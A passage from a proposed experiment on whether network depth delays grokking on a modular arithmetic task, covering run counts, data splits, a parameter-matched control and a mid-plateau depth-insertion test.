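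A first version could use depths of two, four and eight, with and without residual connections and with and without LayerNorm, giving 12 kinds of network. All would have width 512, the same optimiser and the same limit on gradients. Each kind would get three seeds at each of 12 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then ten new seeds at its best combination, for a total of 552 runs. Manir and Rupa's two-layer network took about ten minutes to train for 400,000 steps on a laptop GPU, so these runs would take at least 94 hours. Also running the new seeds at one setting shared by all 12 kinds would add 120 runs.

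The data split should keep (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*) together, either both in the training set or both held out. Otherwise, mirror images will again inflate held-out accuracy during the plateau. The experimenter should record when each network fits its training data, and report networks that never fit it separately from those that memorise it but do not grok.

Even at equal width, eight layers have more parameters than two. For the residual networks, the sham change could arrange the eight blocks in two groups of four. Blocks in the same group would receive the same input, and the network would add up their outputs. This arrangement would have as many blocks and parameters as the eight-layer network, but information could pass through at most two blocks in sequence. If this network grokked as late as the ordinary eight-layer one, the extra parameters would be a better explanation than depth.

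One could check for a general slowdown by giving the training pairs random answers and measuring how long each network takes to memorise them. Random answers have no Fourier solution, so if a deeper network is also slower to memorise them, it is probably slower at learning in general. On the real task, one could use Nanda and colleagues' progress measure to track when the Fourier solution grows, and delete all but the main frequencies from the finished networks to test whether they all rely on it.

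Finally, one could change the depth during the plateau. A residual block whose last weights are zero adds nothing to the output, so one can insert six such blocks into a trained two-layer network without changing its predictions. The experimenter would let the new blocks learn in one copy and keep them frozen at zero in the other. Doing this at several points after memorisation would separate the effect of depth on the plateau from its effect on what the network memorises first. If the copy with active blocks groks later and its Fourier solution also grows later, that would support the hypothesis. If the Fourier solution grows at the same time in both copies and only the jump in accuracy comes later, the extra layers must be slowing something else, such as the removal of the memorised solution.
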